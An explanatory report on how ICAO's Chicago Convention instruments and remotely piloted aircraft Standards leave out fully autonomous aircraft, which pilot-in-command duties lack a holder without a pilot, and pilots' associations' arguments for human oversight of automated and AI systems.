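# Fully Autonomous Aircraft and ICAO's Rules for Remotely Piloted Aircraft

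## What ICAO's rules for remotely piloted aircraft cover and leave out

A fully autonomous aircraft has no pilot on board, and a pilot on the ground cannot intervene in its flight. A remotely piloted aircraft also has no pilot on board, but a person controls it through a data link from a station elsewhere. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency through which 193 States agree common rules for civil aviation. It has been working on rules for remotely piloted aircraft since the late 2000s and has deliberately left fully autonomous aircraft out of them.

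A State may still allow a fully autonomous aircraft to fly over its territory, even though ICAO's rules for remotely piloted aircraft leave such aircraft out. But an operator that wants to fly one between countries has no international standard for designing or operating it, and needs the consent of every State on the route.

### ICAO's instruments and their legal force

ICAO works under the Convention on International Civil Aviation (the Chicago Convention), which States signed in Chicago on 7 December 1944. The Convention's articles are general, and the technical rules are in its 19 Annexes. Annex 1 covers personnel licensing, Annex 2 the rules of the air, Annex 6 the operation of aircraft, and Annex 8 airworthiness. Expert panels draft changes to the Annexes, ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews the drafts, and the Council, which has 36 member States, adopts them.

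The Annexes contain Standards and Recommended Practices. A Standard is a specification that ICAO regards as necessary for the safety or regularity of international flight. States undertake to conform to it, and Article 38 of the Convention obliges a State that cannot comply to notify the Council. A Recommended Practice is a specification that ICAO regards as desirable. States undertake only to "endeavour to conform" to it, and ICAO invites them to report differences that matter for safety. ICAO writes Standards with "shall" and Recommended Practices with "should".

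Neither grade binds an airline or a drone company directly, because each State has to put the text into its own law. For example, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) is a national standards document based on ICAO's text on remotely piloted aircraft.

Manuals rank below the Annexes. ICAO's Secretary General approves them, and they offer only guidance. In the foreword to its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015), ICAO warned readers not to take anything in the manual as contradicting the Annexes. This matters for autonomous aircraft because ICAO made its plainest statements about them in a circular, a manual and a planning document, none of which binds a State.

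### Remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft

ICAO classes any aircraft intended to fly with no pilot on board as "unmanned", or uncrewed. The class includes both drifting weather balloons and large cargo aircraft controlled by licensed professionals.

A remotely piloted aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that someone pilots from a remote pilot station, which can be anything from a hand-held device to a room of consoles. The remote pilot manages the flight over the command link, a data link that ICAO calls the C2 link. ICAO treats the aircraft, its station or stations, the link and any other components named in the approved design as one remotely piloted aircraft system (RPAS). Control may pass from one station to another during a flight, even between countries, but only one station should have control at a time.

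ICAO's manual defines an autonomous aircraft as an uncrewed aircraft that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". An asterisk in the glossary marks the term as having no official status within ICAO. The term "remotely piloted aircraft" has no asterisk and appears in the Annexes.

The definition depends on what the design permits, so a high degree of automation does not make an aircraft autonomous in this sense. The same glossary has a separate entry for an "autonomous operation", meaning a period in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without its pilot intervening. When the command link fails, known as lost link, the aircraft follows a programmed procedure, and its equipment for detecting and avoiding traffic stays active. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) describes a planned warning to the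 crews of intercepting aircraft that a remotely piloted aircraft in this state might react automatically to anything close by. Nobody can manage the flight while the link is down, but the aircraft is still classed as remotely piloted because its design includes a pilot, a station and a link that may come back.

The definition leaves unclear how much a person must be able to do before it counts as intervention. For example, a button that only ends the flight may or may not qualify.

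### How ICAO came to leave autonomous aircraft out

ICAO at first grouped remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft together. In 2003 its Eleventh Air Navigation Conference endorsed a description of uncrewed aircraft that covered both those fully controlled from another place and those that were "programmed and fully autonomous". ICAO's Assembly of all member States endorsed the same understanding in 2004. After two exploratory meetings, in Montréal in 2006 and Florida in 2007, the Air Navigation Commission set up an Unmanned Aircraft Systems Study Group in April 2007, with a remit covering civil uncrewed aircraft in general.

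At its third meeting, from 15 to 18 September 2009, the group concluded that only remotely piloted aircraft could be integrated alongside crewed aircraft at aerodromes and in non-segregated airspace (airspace not reserved for a single user), according to ICAO's history. It therefore narrowed its work to remotely piloted aircraft.

The first published result was Circular 328, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in March 2011. In it, ICAO described the remote pilot's functions as essential to safe and predictable flight among other aircraft, then added, "Fully autonomous aircraft operations are not being considered in this effort". ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, quotes that sentence in its glossary entry *autonomous aircraft*. The circular also excluded free balloons and any other aircraft that nobody can manage in real time.

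In March 2012 ICAO added its first package of binding Standards on remotely piloted aircraft to Annex 2 and to Annex 7, which deals with registration marks. In 2014 the Commission created a Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel to take over from the study group.

The formal scope clause of the 2015 manual, paragraph 1.5.2, excludes "autonomous unmanned aircraft and their operations", again along with free balloons and anything else that cannot be managed in real time. It also excludes State aircraft, recreational models and operations in which one station manages several remotely piloted aircraft at once. The manual would therefore not have covered a company with one employee overseeing a dozen aircraft from one station, even if that employee could have taken control of each of them.

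Two years later, ICAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS) Concept of Operations for International IFR Operations* (2017) described how the organization expected these aircraft to join ordinary traffic. Instrument flight rules (IFR) are the rules for flying by reference to instruments, and airliners normally follow them. The document's timeframe extends to 2031 and beyond, and it covers only certificated systems flying internationally in controlled airspace. It leaves out "fully autonomous aircraft and operations", the carriage of people, and flights at very low or very high altitude.

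On autonomous aircraft, though, ICAO took a different tone from the circular. It wrote that later editions might widen the scope if market or technological changes made it necessary, and that the wider scope was "likely to include" autonomous aircraft and the control of several aircraft by one pilot, since operators were already pursuing both. ICAO attached no date to this forecast and assigned nobody the work.

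No later edition has borne it out. The panel drafted a revision of the manual, with comments due in February 2021, but the drafters explained that the panel had narrowed its Standards "for now" to international flights under instrument rules, as Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO drafting new update of “Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems” document* shows. The panel approved further changes to the manual in March 2026, according to Diotalevi, yet ICAO's online store still lists the first edition of 2015. ICAO's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel (RPASP)* web page still lists the concept of operations among its guidance.

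The exclusion has since moved from guidance into the design of the Standards. Annex 6 Part IV is the newest and largest set of rules on operating remotely piloted aircraft. It leaves out fully autonomous aircraft and operations, according to *Dangerous Goods Provisions to Support Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Ranito, 2025), a paper presented to an ICAO working group. Even without an express exclusion, the definitions would have much the same effect, because Part IV applies to the operation of remotely piloted aircraft systems, and an aircraft with no remote pilot station is not part of such a system.

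### What exclusion means in law

Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, headed "Pilotless aircraft", forbids flying an aircraft without a pilot over a State's territory unless that State has given special authorization. It also commits every State to ensuring that such flights, in regions open to civil aircraft, are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". A 1929 protocol to the Paris Convention, the treaty that preceded the Chicago Convention, contained an almost identical version of the first rule.

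ICAO reads "without a pilot" in Article 8 as "with no pilot on board". It argues that remotely controlled and uncontrolled aircraft both existed by the First World War, so the drafters would have had both in mind. On this reading, the article covers every uncrewed aircraft, and an autonomous one may lawfully enter a foreign State that consents.

Remotely piloted aircraft also need that consent. At a workshop in Nairobi in June 2025, ICAO (2025) still listed special authorization as the first prerequisite for an international flight, ahead of an airworthy aircraft, a licensed pilot and a certificated operator. States have no common basis for granting that authorization to an autonomous aircraft.

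Annex 2 gives States a basis for authorizing flights by remotely piloted aircraft. Its Appendix 4 lists what the operator must put in a request, which has to reach each State at least seven days before the flight unless the State sets another period. The operator attaches the relevant certificates and the remote pilots' licences. States can agree on simpler procedures for particular types of aircraft. The operator of an autonomous aircraft has no pilot's licence to attach, and the Appendix doesn't provide a substitute.

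Recognition of certificates is the larger gap. Article 31 of the Convention requires a certificate of airworthiness for every aircraft in international navigation. Under Article 33, other States must accept the certificate issued by the State of registration if the requirements behind it equal or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. An airliner can therefore fly to dozens of countries without each of them examining its design. ICAO has set no minimum for autonomous aircraft, so a foreign regulator has no minimum to compare the certificate's requirements with and must either study the design itself or trust the regulator that approved it.

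ICAO Assembly Resolution A38-12 softens this somewhat. Until international Standards for a category of aircraft come into force, States are to recognize certificates that the State of registration issued under its national rules. ICAO discussed the resolution only in connection with remotely piloted aircraft, though its wording could extend to autonomous ones. But ICAO added that nobody need assume such certificates meet the Annexes, and that Article 8 leaves each State absolute sovereignty over the authorization, so a State could accept the certificate and still refuse the flight.

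Many remotely piloted aircraft are outside the Standards too. The foreword to Part IV, as reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, sorts operations with uncrewed aircraft into three categories by risk. "Open" operations are low-risk flights within fixed limits and need no prior authorization. "Specific" operations need prior authorization based on a risk assessment. "Certified" operations carry risks comparable to those of crewed aviation, and regulators likewise require a certificated aircraft, a certificated operator and a licensed crew. Part IV applies only to the certified category. Open and specific operations may cross borders under the national rules of each State involved.

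A small delivery drone with a remote pilot is therefore also outside ICAO's operating Standards. But its maker could build a larger model and have it certified, which would bring it under those Standards. The maker of an autonomous aircraft cannot do this, however safe the design is, because the certified category presupposes a remote crew.

### The rules in late 2026

When the Council adopted Part IV in 2024, ICAO described the framework as based on three documents: a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an RPAS operator certificate.

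The licensing provisions in Annex 1 came first and have applied since 2022. ICAO's *Approval of Amendment 6 to the PANS TRG RPV Licensing* (2018) set 3 November 2022 as the start date for the matching training procedures. An applicant for the licence must be at least 18, complete an approved course and hold a current medical assessment.

Annex 8, which covers airworthiness, has new parts on remotely piloted aeroplanes, remotely piloted helicopters and remote pilot stations. The type certificate, the document in which a State defines a design and certifies that it meets the requirements, must cover the station and the command link as well as the aircraft. These provisions apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's 2025 workshop material.

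Annex 6 Part IV covers the operator certificate, and its timetable has slipped. The Council adopted Part IV on 18 March 2024. It took legal effect on 22 July 2024, and States were to apply it from 26 November 2026. But the Air Navigation Commission was concerned that related rules on air traffic management, on detecting and avoiding other aircraft and on the command link would not be ready by then. It first considered moving the date to November 2028 and then agreed on November 2030, according to the *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026) from IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation.

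The Council makes the final decision on the postponement. In April 2026, Diotalevi, who represents the same federation on the RPAS panel, described the postponement as a recommendation to the Council, and neither report records a decision. The original date has passed, but that alone does not establish that Part IV applies. The panel approved its remaining packages of rules in March 2026, and the Commission still had to review them before they could go to the Council.

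## What a pilot in command does, and which duties have no holder without one

The pilot in command is responsible for a flight. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), the eleventh edition of Annex 2, defines this person as the pilot whom the operator, or the owner in private flying, designates "as being in command and charged with the safe conduct of a flight". A remote pilot in command has the same role from the ground.

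An operator could not designate the aircraft's software as pilot in command, because ICAO defines a remote pilot as "a person" and only a person could meet the licence's age and medical requirements.

Annex 2 still applies to autonomous aircraft. Its applicability clause covers every aircraft that carries a member State's nationality and registration marks, with no exception for aircraft without a pilot. A State can publish different rules for its own territory, but over the high seas the Annex applies "without exception". A State that reassigned the pilot's duties under its own law would therefore not settle who holds them on an ocean crossing.

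Most of these duties involve some mix of tasks, judgments and legal status. Turning right when another aircraft approaches head-on is a task that a machine can perform. Deciding that an emergency justifies breaking a rule is a judgment, and if nobody can make it during the flight, somebody has to make it in advance. Being open to prosecution is a legal status that only a person or a company can hold.

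### Following the rules of the air, and breaking them

Paragraph 2.3.1 of Annex 2 makes the pilot in command responsible for operating the aircraft according to the rules of the air, "whether manipulating the controls or not". It also allows the pilot to depart from the rules when this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety".

Software can largely handle the task of following the rules, such as keeping an aircraft above a minimum height or at an assigned level. Responsibility for compliance is a status that someone can hold without doing the flying. ICAO already holds the captain responsible whether or not they are at the controls, which covers flying done by a co-pilot or an autopilot. An operator could carry the same responsibility if ICAO's text assigned it to the operator.

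The power to depart from the rules is harder to assign. A pilot uses it when following a rule would be dangerous, often in circumstances that the rule's drafters did not foresee. An autonomous aircraft can break a rule only if its designers programmed it to or gave its software the latitude to. Somebody has therefore decided before the emergency, at least in outline, what counts as "absolutely necessary". A regulator that certifies such a program has in effect approved a standing exception to the rules, and Annex 2 has no test for how wide that exception may be. A designer could avoid the problem by allowing no departures, but the aircraft would then follow a rule even when this caused an accident that a pilot would have avoided.

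ICAO accepts programmed behaviour for part of a flight. Under Annex 6 Part IV, as the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji reproduces it, a remotely piloted aircraft that loses its command link must be able to follow a "pre-programmed and predictable flight profile". This works because controllers know in advance what the aircraft will do. The power to break the rules, by contrast, is useful when it lets a pilot do something nobody planned.

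Part IV also requires the remote pilot in command to notify the authorities "without delay" when an emergency forces a violation of local regulations. The State concerned may demand a report as well, normally within ten days. An aircraft can send the notice and supply the data for the report, and an employee of the operator can sign it, so these duties need a pilot only because the rule assigns them to one.

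### Final authority over the aircraft

Paragraph 2.4 of Annex 2 gives the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command", so if, for example, the company wants the flight to continue and the pilot wants to divert, the pilot decides.

The operator already holds much of the authority over a remotely piloted flight. Part IV gives the operator "operational control", the authority to start, continue, divert or end a flight. The operator may delegate this only to the remote pilot in command and, if its approved procedures use one, to a flight dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground.

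A company can therefore hold final authority in law, but with an autonomous aircraft it would have no way to use that authority after take-off. Giving the company a way to order a diversion would solve this, but the order might count as intervention in the management of the flight, and the aircraft would then fall outside ICAO's definition of autonomous. Amending the definition of "pilot in command" could not resolve that conflict.

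### Checks before departure

Paragraph 2.3.2 requires the pilot in command to become familiar with "all available information appropriate to the intended operation". For instrument flights and flights away from the aerodrome's vicinity, this includes the weather, the fuel needed and an alternative plan. Part IV also requires a signed check. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, a flight may not begin until completed forms certify that the remote pilot in command is satisfied on eleven points, including the aircraft's airworthiness, its loading, the expected availability of the command link and the special authorization under Article 8.

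This gap is almost entirely one of wording, because the aircraft is still on the ground and a qualified employee can inspect it, study the forecast and refuse to release it. The points about the remote pilot station and the link would no longer apply.

A second remote pilot in command who takes over during a long flight must approve the operational flight plan before accepting command. A person therefore reviews the plan again several hours into the flight, with newer information. An autonomous aircraft's software could recalculate its fuel and check the weather, but the flight would lose the safeguard of a second human review.

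### Air traffic control and other aircraft

A controlled flight needs a clearance from air traffic control and must keep to it. A pilot in command who finds a clearance unsatisfactory may request another, according to a note to paragraph 3.6.1.1. Paragraph 3.6.2.1 allows the aircraft to deviate from its clearance in an emergency that needs immediate action, but the controller must be notified as soon as circumstances permit.

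Receiving a clearance, checking it against the aircraft's performance and carrying it out are tasks. Controllers and pilots already exchange some messages as text over a data link. ICAO defines that service as communication "between controller and pilot", but a wider definition could include aircraft without a pilot. An aircraft could take instructions from a controller and still be autonomous, because the controller is not its pilot. Voice radio is harder, because Part IV requires operators to ensure that remote crews can speak and understand the language used on the radio but has no equivalent test for software.

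A pilot uses judgment in deciding whether to refuse a clearance. Some refusals follow from a calculation, such as one showing that the engines cannot deliver the required climb. A pilot may also query an instruction because it sounds as if the controller meant it for another flight. Without a pilot, the software would be the only check on the aircraft's side against a controller's mistake.

Under paragraph 3.2, nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of responsibility for taking the action that "will best avert collision". ICAO rearranged this part of the Annex in 2006 to stress the pilot's responsibility. ICAO likewise defines the airborne collision avoidance system as equipment that gives "advice to the pilot".

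Avoiding traffic is nevertheless the duty that fits a machine best. ICAO addresses its right-of-way rules to the aircraft and defines "detect and avoid" as a capability, without specifying who exercises it. The equipment must work well enough, but that is a technical question, and the rules need little change. A few rules assume a human observer. For example, an aircraft "that is aware that another is compelled to land" must give way to it, and sometimes a pilot can learn this only by hearing another crew on the radio.

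### Orders to land

Under Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, a State may require a civil aircraft to land at a designated airport if it is flying over the State's territory without authority. The State may also give other instructions to end the violation. "Every civil aircraft" must comply, and States must set severe penalties for disobedience. The duty falls on the aircraft, and a State can impose the penalty on an operator, so the article can apply to an aircraft without a pilot.

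When a military aircraft intercepts a civil one, the two crews rely heavily on visual signals to confirm what each intends. Diotalevi reports that this reliance already causes significant difficulty for uncrewed aircraft. ICAO wrote in its manual that the pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft will have to be able to comply with instructions given electronically or visually, and to divert.

A task force of ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft has worked on the problem since 2020. Its main amendments include a standard phrase, "LOST C2 LINK", for interceptions in which the parties do not share a language. Two other ICAO panels asked for a safety assessment of interceptions, especially during a lost link. The ICAO online store's listing for *Annex 2* (2026) shows an Amendment 49 dated August 2026 but does not describe it.

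When a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link, no pilot can carry out an order to fly to an airport that was not in its plan. It then resembles an autonomous aircraft, except that the link may come back. An autonomous aircraft would need to recognize the order itself, distinguish a genuine order from a false one and work out the route. ICAO has no agreed procedure for giving such an order to a machine.

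### Licences

Article 32 requires "the pilot of every aircraft" in international navigation, and the rest of the operating crew, to hold licences issued or validated by the State of registration. Article 29 requires the aircraft to carry those licences. Taken literally, Article 32 seems to rule out an international flight with no pilot at all.

ICAO reads Article 32 more narrowly. Its manual states that the drafters wrote the article for people who work on board, so it does not apply to remote pilots. The ICAO Secretariat explains this reading in *Study of Legal Issues Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2015), which it prepared for ICAO's Legal Committee. Since ICAO takes "without a pilot" in Article 8 to mean with no pilot on board, the Secretariat takes "pilot" in Article 32 to mean a pilot on board as well.

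Under this reading, other States have no treaty duty to recognize a remote pilot's licence, because Article 33, on mutual recognition, refers to the licences that Article 32 requires. The Secretariat concluded that Assembly Resolution A38-12 does not require recognition either, and suggested that ICAO might adopt a specific Standard on it. ICAO had already adopted a Standard requiring the licence itself, in a 2012 amendment to Annex 2.

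The same reading is helpful for autonomous aircraft. If Article 32 covers only people on board, an aircraft with nobody on board does not breach it by having no licensed pilot. Article 29 causes no difficulty either, because there are no crew licences to carry. The obligation to have a licensed remote pilot comes from an Annex, which ICAO can change without amending the treaty. But a manual and a Secretariat study do not bind States, so a State could still insist on the literal wording.

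A licence also lets a State test the competence of whoever controls the flight, and suspend that person afterwards. Software cannot hold a licence, so a State would have to assess it through the certificates for the aircraft and the operator.

### People on board

Annex 6 Part I makes the pilot in command of a commercial aeroplane responsible for the safety of everyone on board once the doors close. The 1963 Tokyo Convention, a treaty on offences committed aboard aircraft, gives the "aircraft commander" additional powers that resemble those of a police officer.

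The commander may restrain a passenger if the commander has reasonable grounds to believe that the passenger has committed, or is about to commit, an offence or an act that endangers safety or good order. The commander can order the crew to help but can only ask other passengers. After landing, the commander may remove the restrained passenger from the aircraft and, for a serious offence, hand that person over to the authorities. The treaty protects the commander and anyone who helped from liability for actions taken under these provisions.

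Software could detect a fight and divert the flight, but it cannot hold the legal power to authorize one person to restrain another, or form the belief that power depends on. The Tokyo Convention does not define "aircraft commander", so a State might try giving the role to a senior member of the cabin crew. On an air taxi with passengers and no crew, nobody on board would hold the role. The treaty would still allow passengers to take reasonable preventive measures without authorization when immediately necessary for safety, but they could not exercise the commander's other powers.

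Cargo flights avoid the problem. Part IV does not yet support carrying people on remotely piloted aircraft either. In the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's reproduction of Part IV, the provisions on passengers are headings marked "Reserved for future use".

### Reporting accidents and facing prosecution

Part IV makes the remote pilot in command responsible for notifying the nearest authorities, "by the quickest available means", of an accident that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. ICAO recommends that the operator do this if the pilot cannot. Making that recommendation a Standard would cover autonomous aircraft, and the aircraft could send the first alert.

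Article 12 commits each State to ensure that aircraft comply with the rules of the air and to prosecute "all persons violating the regulations applicable". A company can be a person in law, so the treaty does not require the violator to be a pilot. Identifying who broke the rule is harder. Some provisions of Annex 2 name the pilot in command, and without one nobody has breached them. Others mention only the aircraft, such as the ban on operating one "in a negligent or reckless manner". A court can apply that ban to the operator, since ICAO's definition of an operator includes organizations. National law would still have to define when a company commits the offence, which is a separate matter from who pays compensation after a crash.

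### Which gaps a new definition would close

The table sorts the duties by what they consist of and by what prevents an autonomous aircraft from meeting them.

| Duty | Provision | Task, judgment or status | Obstacle without a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules of the air | Annex 2, 2.3.1 | Task; answering for it is a status | Wording |
| Break the rules when safety requires it | Annex 2, 2.3.1 | Judgment | Real gap: no limits on what designers may decide in advance |
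| Hold final authority | Annex 2, 2.4 | Judgment and status | Real gap: an operator can hold it but not use it in flight |
| Check the flight before departure | Annex 2, 2.3.2; Annex 6 Part IV, 4.3.1 | Task; signing is a status | Wording |
| Answer air traffic control | Annex 2, 3.6 | Task; refusing is a judgment | Wording for routine messages; real gap for refusals |
| Avoid other traffic | Annex 2, 3.2 | Task; answering for it is a status | Mostly wording |
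| Obey an order to land | Article 3 bis | Task | Real gap in procedures, none in the treaty |
| Hold a licence | Articles 29 and 32; Annex 2, Appendix 4 | Status | None in the treaty on ICAO's reading; States need another test of competence |
| Take charge of people on board | Annex 6 Part I; Tokyo Convention | Judgment and status | Real gap if there is no crew; does not arise for cargo |
| Report accidents | Annex 6 Part IV, 4.6.3 | Task | Wording |
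| Be open to prosecution | Article 12 | Status | Wording in Annex 2; national law must identify the offender |

Where the obstacle is wording, ICAO could remove it fairly simply by changing a definition. ICAO treats a definition as an essential part of every Standard that uses the term, so a change to the definition changes all of those Standards. If "pilot in command" included an organization that the operator designates, the duties to check, report and answer for a flight would all have a holder. Some national reforms reassign the duties in a similar way.

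On ICAO's reading, none of the Chicago Convention's articles on these duties needs to change. This matters because the Convention is harder to amend than its Annexes. The Council can amend an Annex by a two-thirds vote, but amending the Convention takes a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of member States. Article 3 bis, an amendment the Assembly adopted in 1984, did not come into force until 1998.

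A new definition would still leave no one able to make decisions during the flight. Annex 2 already covers one kind of aircraft without a pilot in command, the unmanned free balloon. Appendix 5 of the annex has provisions on equipment, ending the flight and reporting the balloon's position. But no one has to choose between airports for a drifting balloon, so those rules offer little help with the judgments a pilot makes in an emergency.

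### An engine fault at a border

Suppose an autonomous twin-engine cargo aircraft is flying from State A, where it is registered, to State B. Both States have authorized the flight. As the aircraft crosses the border, one engine loses power. The closest suitable runway is in State C, which the operator never asked for permission. Annex 6 Part IV shows what ICAO expects of a remotely piloted aircraft in the same position, though it would not cover this autonomous one.

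Much of the response to an engine failure depends on planning. Part IV generally limits remotely piloted aircraft to routes that allow a safe forced landing if a critical engine fails. The aircraft must also carry enough fuel to divert, hold for 15 minutes and land if an engine fails at the worst point of the route. An operator can meet both requirements without a pilot, and software can detect the fault and transmit a distress signal, so any gap at this stage is in the wording of the rules.

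A controller in State B, who has other traffic below, then tells the aircraft to maintain its level, which it cannot do on one engine. The software can calculate this, request a lower level and, if necessary, start descending before the controller answers. Paragraph 3.6.2.1 of Annex 2 refers to "immediate action by the aircraft", but it describes the deviation as an exercise of "emergency authority", and the general power to break the rules belongs to the pilot in command. If ICAO gave that power to the operator, the paragraph's wording would cover this case.

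The case is harder if the aircraft could hold its level for ten minutes by running the remaining engine beyond its normal limits. Descending at once risks a collision, while staying level risks losing that engine too. The present text relies on a pilot to compare the two risks at that moment. For an autonomous aircraft, designers must decide beforehand how much risk to the engine is acceptable for a given reduction in the risk of collision. A new definition could make the operator responsible for the outcome, but it would leave open who may set that threshold and what happens if State B would have set it differently from State A.

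The aircraft must also choose where to land. Part IV tells remote pilots to put the safety of people on the ground ahead of recovering the aircraft, and to reassess possible sites during the flight. It lists six considerations:

- the terrain and any obstructions
- population density
- access for recovery or firefighting
- nearby aerodromes
- the possibility of landing on open water
- any dangerous goods on board

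ICAO acknowledges that a remote pilot may see little of the ground and will rely more on advance planning, so part of this judgment already happens before departure.

Part IV leaves the pilot to decide how to weigh these considerations. Suppose, with invented figures, that flying to the runway carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone on the ground, while landing in an empty field carries a 1 in 200,000 chance but destroys the aircraft. The rule, read strictly, favours the field because it puts people before the aircraft. A pilot might reasonably choose the runway because both risks are so small. A programmer has to specify how large a difference in risk justifies losing the aircraft, and Part IV gives no figure.

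ICAO advises in its manual that an operator needs prior authorization from any State whose airspace it can reasonably expect to enter, including a State where it has chosen an emergency alternate. An unforeseen emergency is exempt. A pilot who turns towards State C without having planned to fits that exception well. An autonomous aircraft can select the runway in State C only if the runway is in its data or its software can find it by some general method. If the operator loaded State C's airports as emergency options, it foresaw the diversion and should have asked permission. An operator might have to seek authorization from every State within diversion range, or remove those States' runways from the software and make the aircraft less safe. Redefining the pilot in command would not change this, though States could agree in advance to accept emergency diversions.

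State C may not know why the aircraft has arrived. If it sends an interceptor and orders a landing at a more distant airport, a pilot can explain by radio that the aircraft cannot reach it. An autonomous aircraft might treat the interceptor as ordinary traffic and turn away, which the interceptor's crew could mistake for defiance. Software could broadcast a message about the failed engine, but ICAO would first have to agree on the message's form and on how crews should respond.

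After the landing, State B can ask for a report on why the aircraft did not follow its controller's instructions. The operator can supply one within ten days, together with the recorded data. Without a pilot to tell them what seemed necessary at the time, investigators would have to reconstruct the decision from the software and its design records. The engineers who set the threshold might work for a manufacturer in a fourth country.

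## The case for requiring a remote pilot

A remote pilot with a working link could have handled much of the flight with the failed engine. The pilot could have compared the risks of staying level and of descending, told the controller why the aircraft could not comply, and explained the diversion to State C. ICAO's study group wanted a remote pilot for every uncrewed aircraft flying among crewed ones, and airline pilots' associations still do.

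### Working with air traffic control

Controllers keep aircraft apart by giving instructions and expecting prompt answers. In its manual, ICAO envisaged remotely piloted aircraft as equal partners in this system, able to deal with controllers and other aircraft "on a real-time basis". Its 2011 circular had already required them to have a responsible pilot in order to join. According to AviationHunt's *Unmanned Aircraft*, ICAO said the pilot could use an autopilot, but technology would not take over the pilot's responsibility in the foreseeable future.

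In its 2017 concept of operations, ICAO set out what joining would require. Remotely piloted aircraft must follow the procedures for crewed aircraft as nearly as practicable, without making aviation less safe or less efficient for others. ICAO then listed eight assumptions for all operations:

- Airspace stays open to every remotely piloted aircraft that meets the conditions for using it.
- New types of operation may need new rules, but only the minimum necessary for safety.
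- The aircraft can follow the normal and contingency procedures for its airspace and aerodromes.
- The flight does not impede other users or endanger people and property on the ground.
- The aircraft follows the rules of the air.
- The system meets the requirements for certification, registration and approval.
- The operator meets the requirements for its own certificate or approval.
- The remote pilot is competent, licensed and able to take responsibility for a safe flight.

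Only the last assumption refers to a pilot. An autonomous aircraft could in principle meet the other seven, so they support requiring a remote pilot only if a person is needed to meet them in practice.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argued in a May 2017 position paper that autonomous aircraft could not currently join shared airspace. Annex 2 allows the pilot in command to break the rules of the air for safety. According to IFALPA, shared airspace operates on the assumption that every aircraft has someone with this power, and an autonomous aircraft does not. Newbery (2017) sent the position paper to Hong Kong's legislature on behalf of the local pilots' association, in *Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

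Part of this argument is circular. The rule gives the power to a pilot because its drafters assumed there would be one, and ICAO could amend the rule. But an amendment would not give the aircraft a way to deal with a danger that its designers had not foreseen, so that part of IFALPA's objection still holds. IFALPA also acknowledged an exception for unmanned free balloons, which already fly as autonomous aircraft under Annex 2.

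IFALPA also rejected the obvious compromises of changing the rules for crewed aircraft to make room for uncrewed ones and closing airspace to crewed aircraft for the benefit of autonomous ones. These positions leave an autonomous aircraft almost nowhere to fly except airspace that crewed aircraft do not use. IFALPA has kept to this approach, asking in *Introduction of Emerging Technology Aircraft in Civil Airspace* (2025) that new kinds of aircraft fit into existing traffic management without restricting current users.

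The air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA, raised related concerns in a 2026 paper on emergency systems that can take over a conventionally piloted aircraft, for example when the crew reacts inadequately. The federation warned that people in air traffic management still know little about these systems, and that current procedures do not fully deal with the effects on controllers and nearby traffic. If controllers are unprepared for these rare takeovers, they are probably even less prepared for aircraft that always fly themselves.

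An aircraft with a remote pilot may still not fit easily among other traffic. The command link adds a delay between the pilot's action and the aircraft's response, and ICAO's panel has been checking whether current separation distances allow for this delay. Diotalevi reports that remotely piloted aircraft might need wider spacing, especially around airports, and would regard that as "a major defeat" for the panel, because the panel has always assumed that controllers could treat these aircraft like any others. An aircraft that makes its decisions on board would not have this particular delay.

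### A licensed person to hold responsible

In a 2017 paper, IFALPA called for a "responsible person in command" of every uncrewed aircraft at all times, with suitable training and "an independent safety mandate". Independence matters because an operator has commercial reasons to complete a flight, while a pilot can refuse or divert. A State could transfer the pilot's legal responsibility to the operator, but the pilot is there to resist the operator's commercial pressure.

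ICAO took a similar position in the concept of operations. System designs had to leave responsibility and liability for safe operation with the operator and its flight crew, and remote pilots had to be able to override automated functions. ICAO allowed exceptions for actions too urgent for a person to override safely, such as a last-moment manoeuvre to avoid a collision, and for tasks so complex that human intervention would be unreasonable. The second exception could become very wide, because leaving the pilot out becomes easier to justify as the machine's task becomes more complex.

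Pilots' associations now apply the argument to artificial intelligence. In their 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA want AI systems to offer a pilot options, show how they arrived at them and leave the choice to the pilot. They warn that if a pilot and an AI system shared decisions, nobody might know which of them was responsible. A pilot might then choose the action that best avoids blame over the one with the best outcome.

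The two associations add that people who remain accountable for a decision need a matching degree of control over it. This counts against holding a supervisor liable as a pilot without giving them the same powers. A regulator could suspend such a supervisor after an accident they might have been unable to prevent. The same problem arises when a remote pilot loses the link, because the pilot is still in command but cannot direct the flight.

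IFALPA has a professional interest in the outcome. On its current web page, *Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, it calls for human oversight by trained and accountable professionals and wants the pilot community to include and represent remote pilots.

### Software that regulators cannot yet assure

Engineers usually get aviation software approved by breaking its intended function into requirements and showing that the software meets each one. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told Asian and Pacific regulators that this is difficult for systems that learn from data. Their behaviour depends on their training data and may change when operating conditions or data quality change. ECA and IFALPA consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for use on board aircraft.

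Regulators are working on the problem. EASA sorts AI in aviation into four levels, from level 0, where AI only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Its March 2024 guidance covered level 1, where AI assists people, and level 2, where AI acts under human oversight. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new edition of its guidance in June 2026. "Not yet" therefore still fairly describes the position in late 2026.

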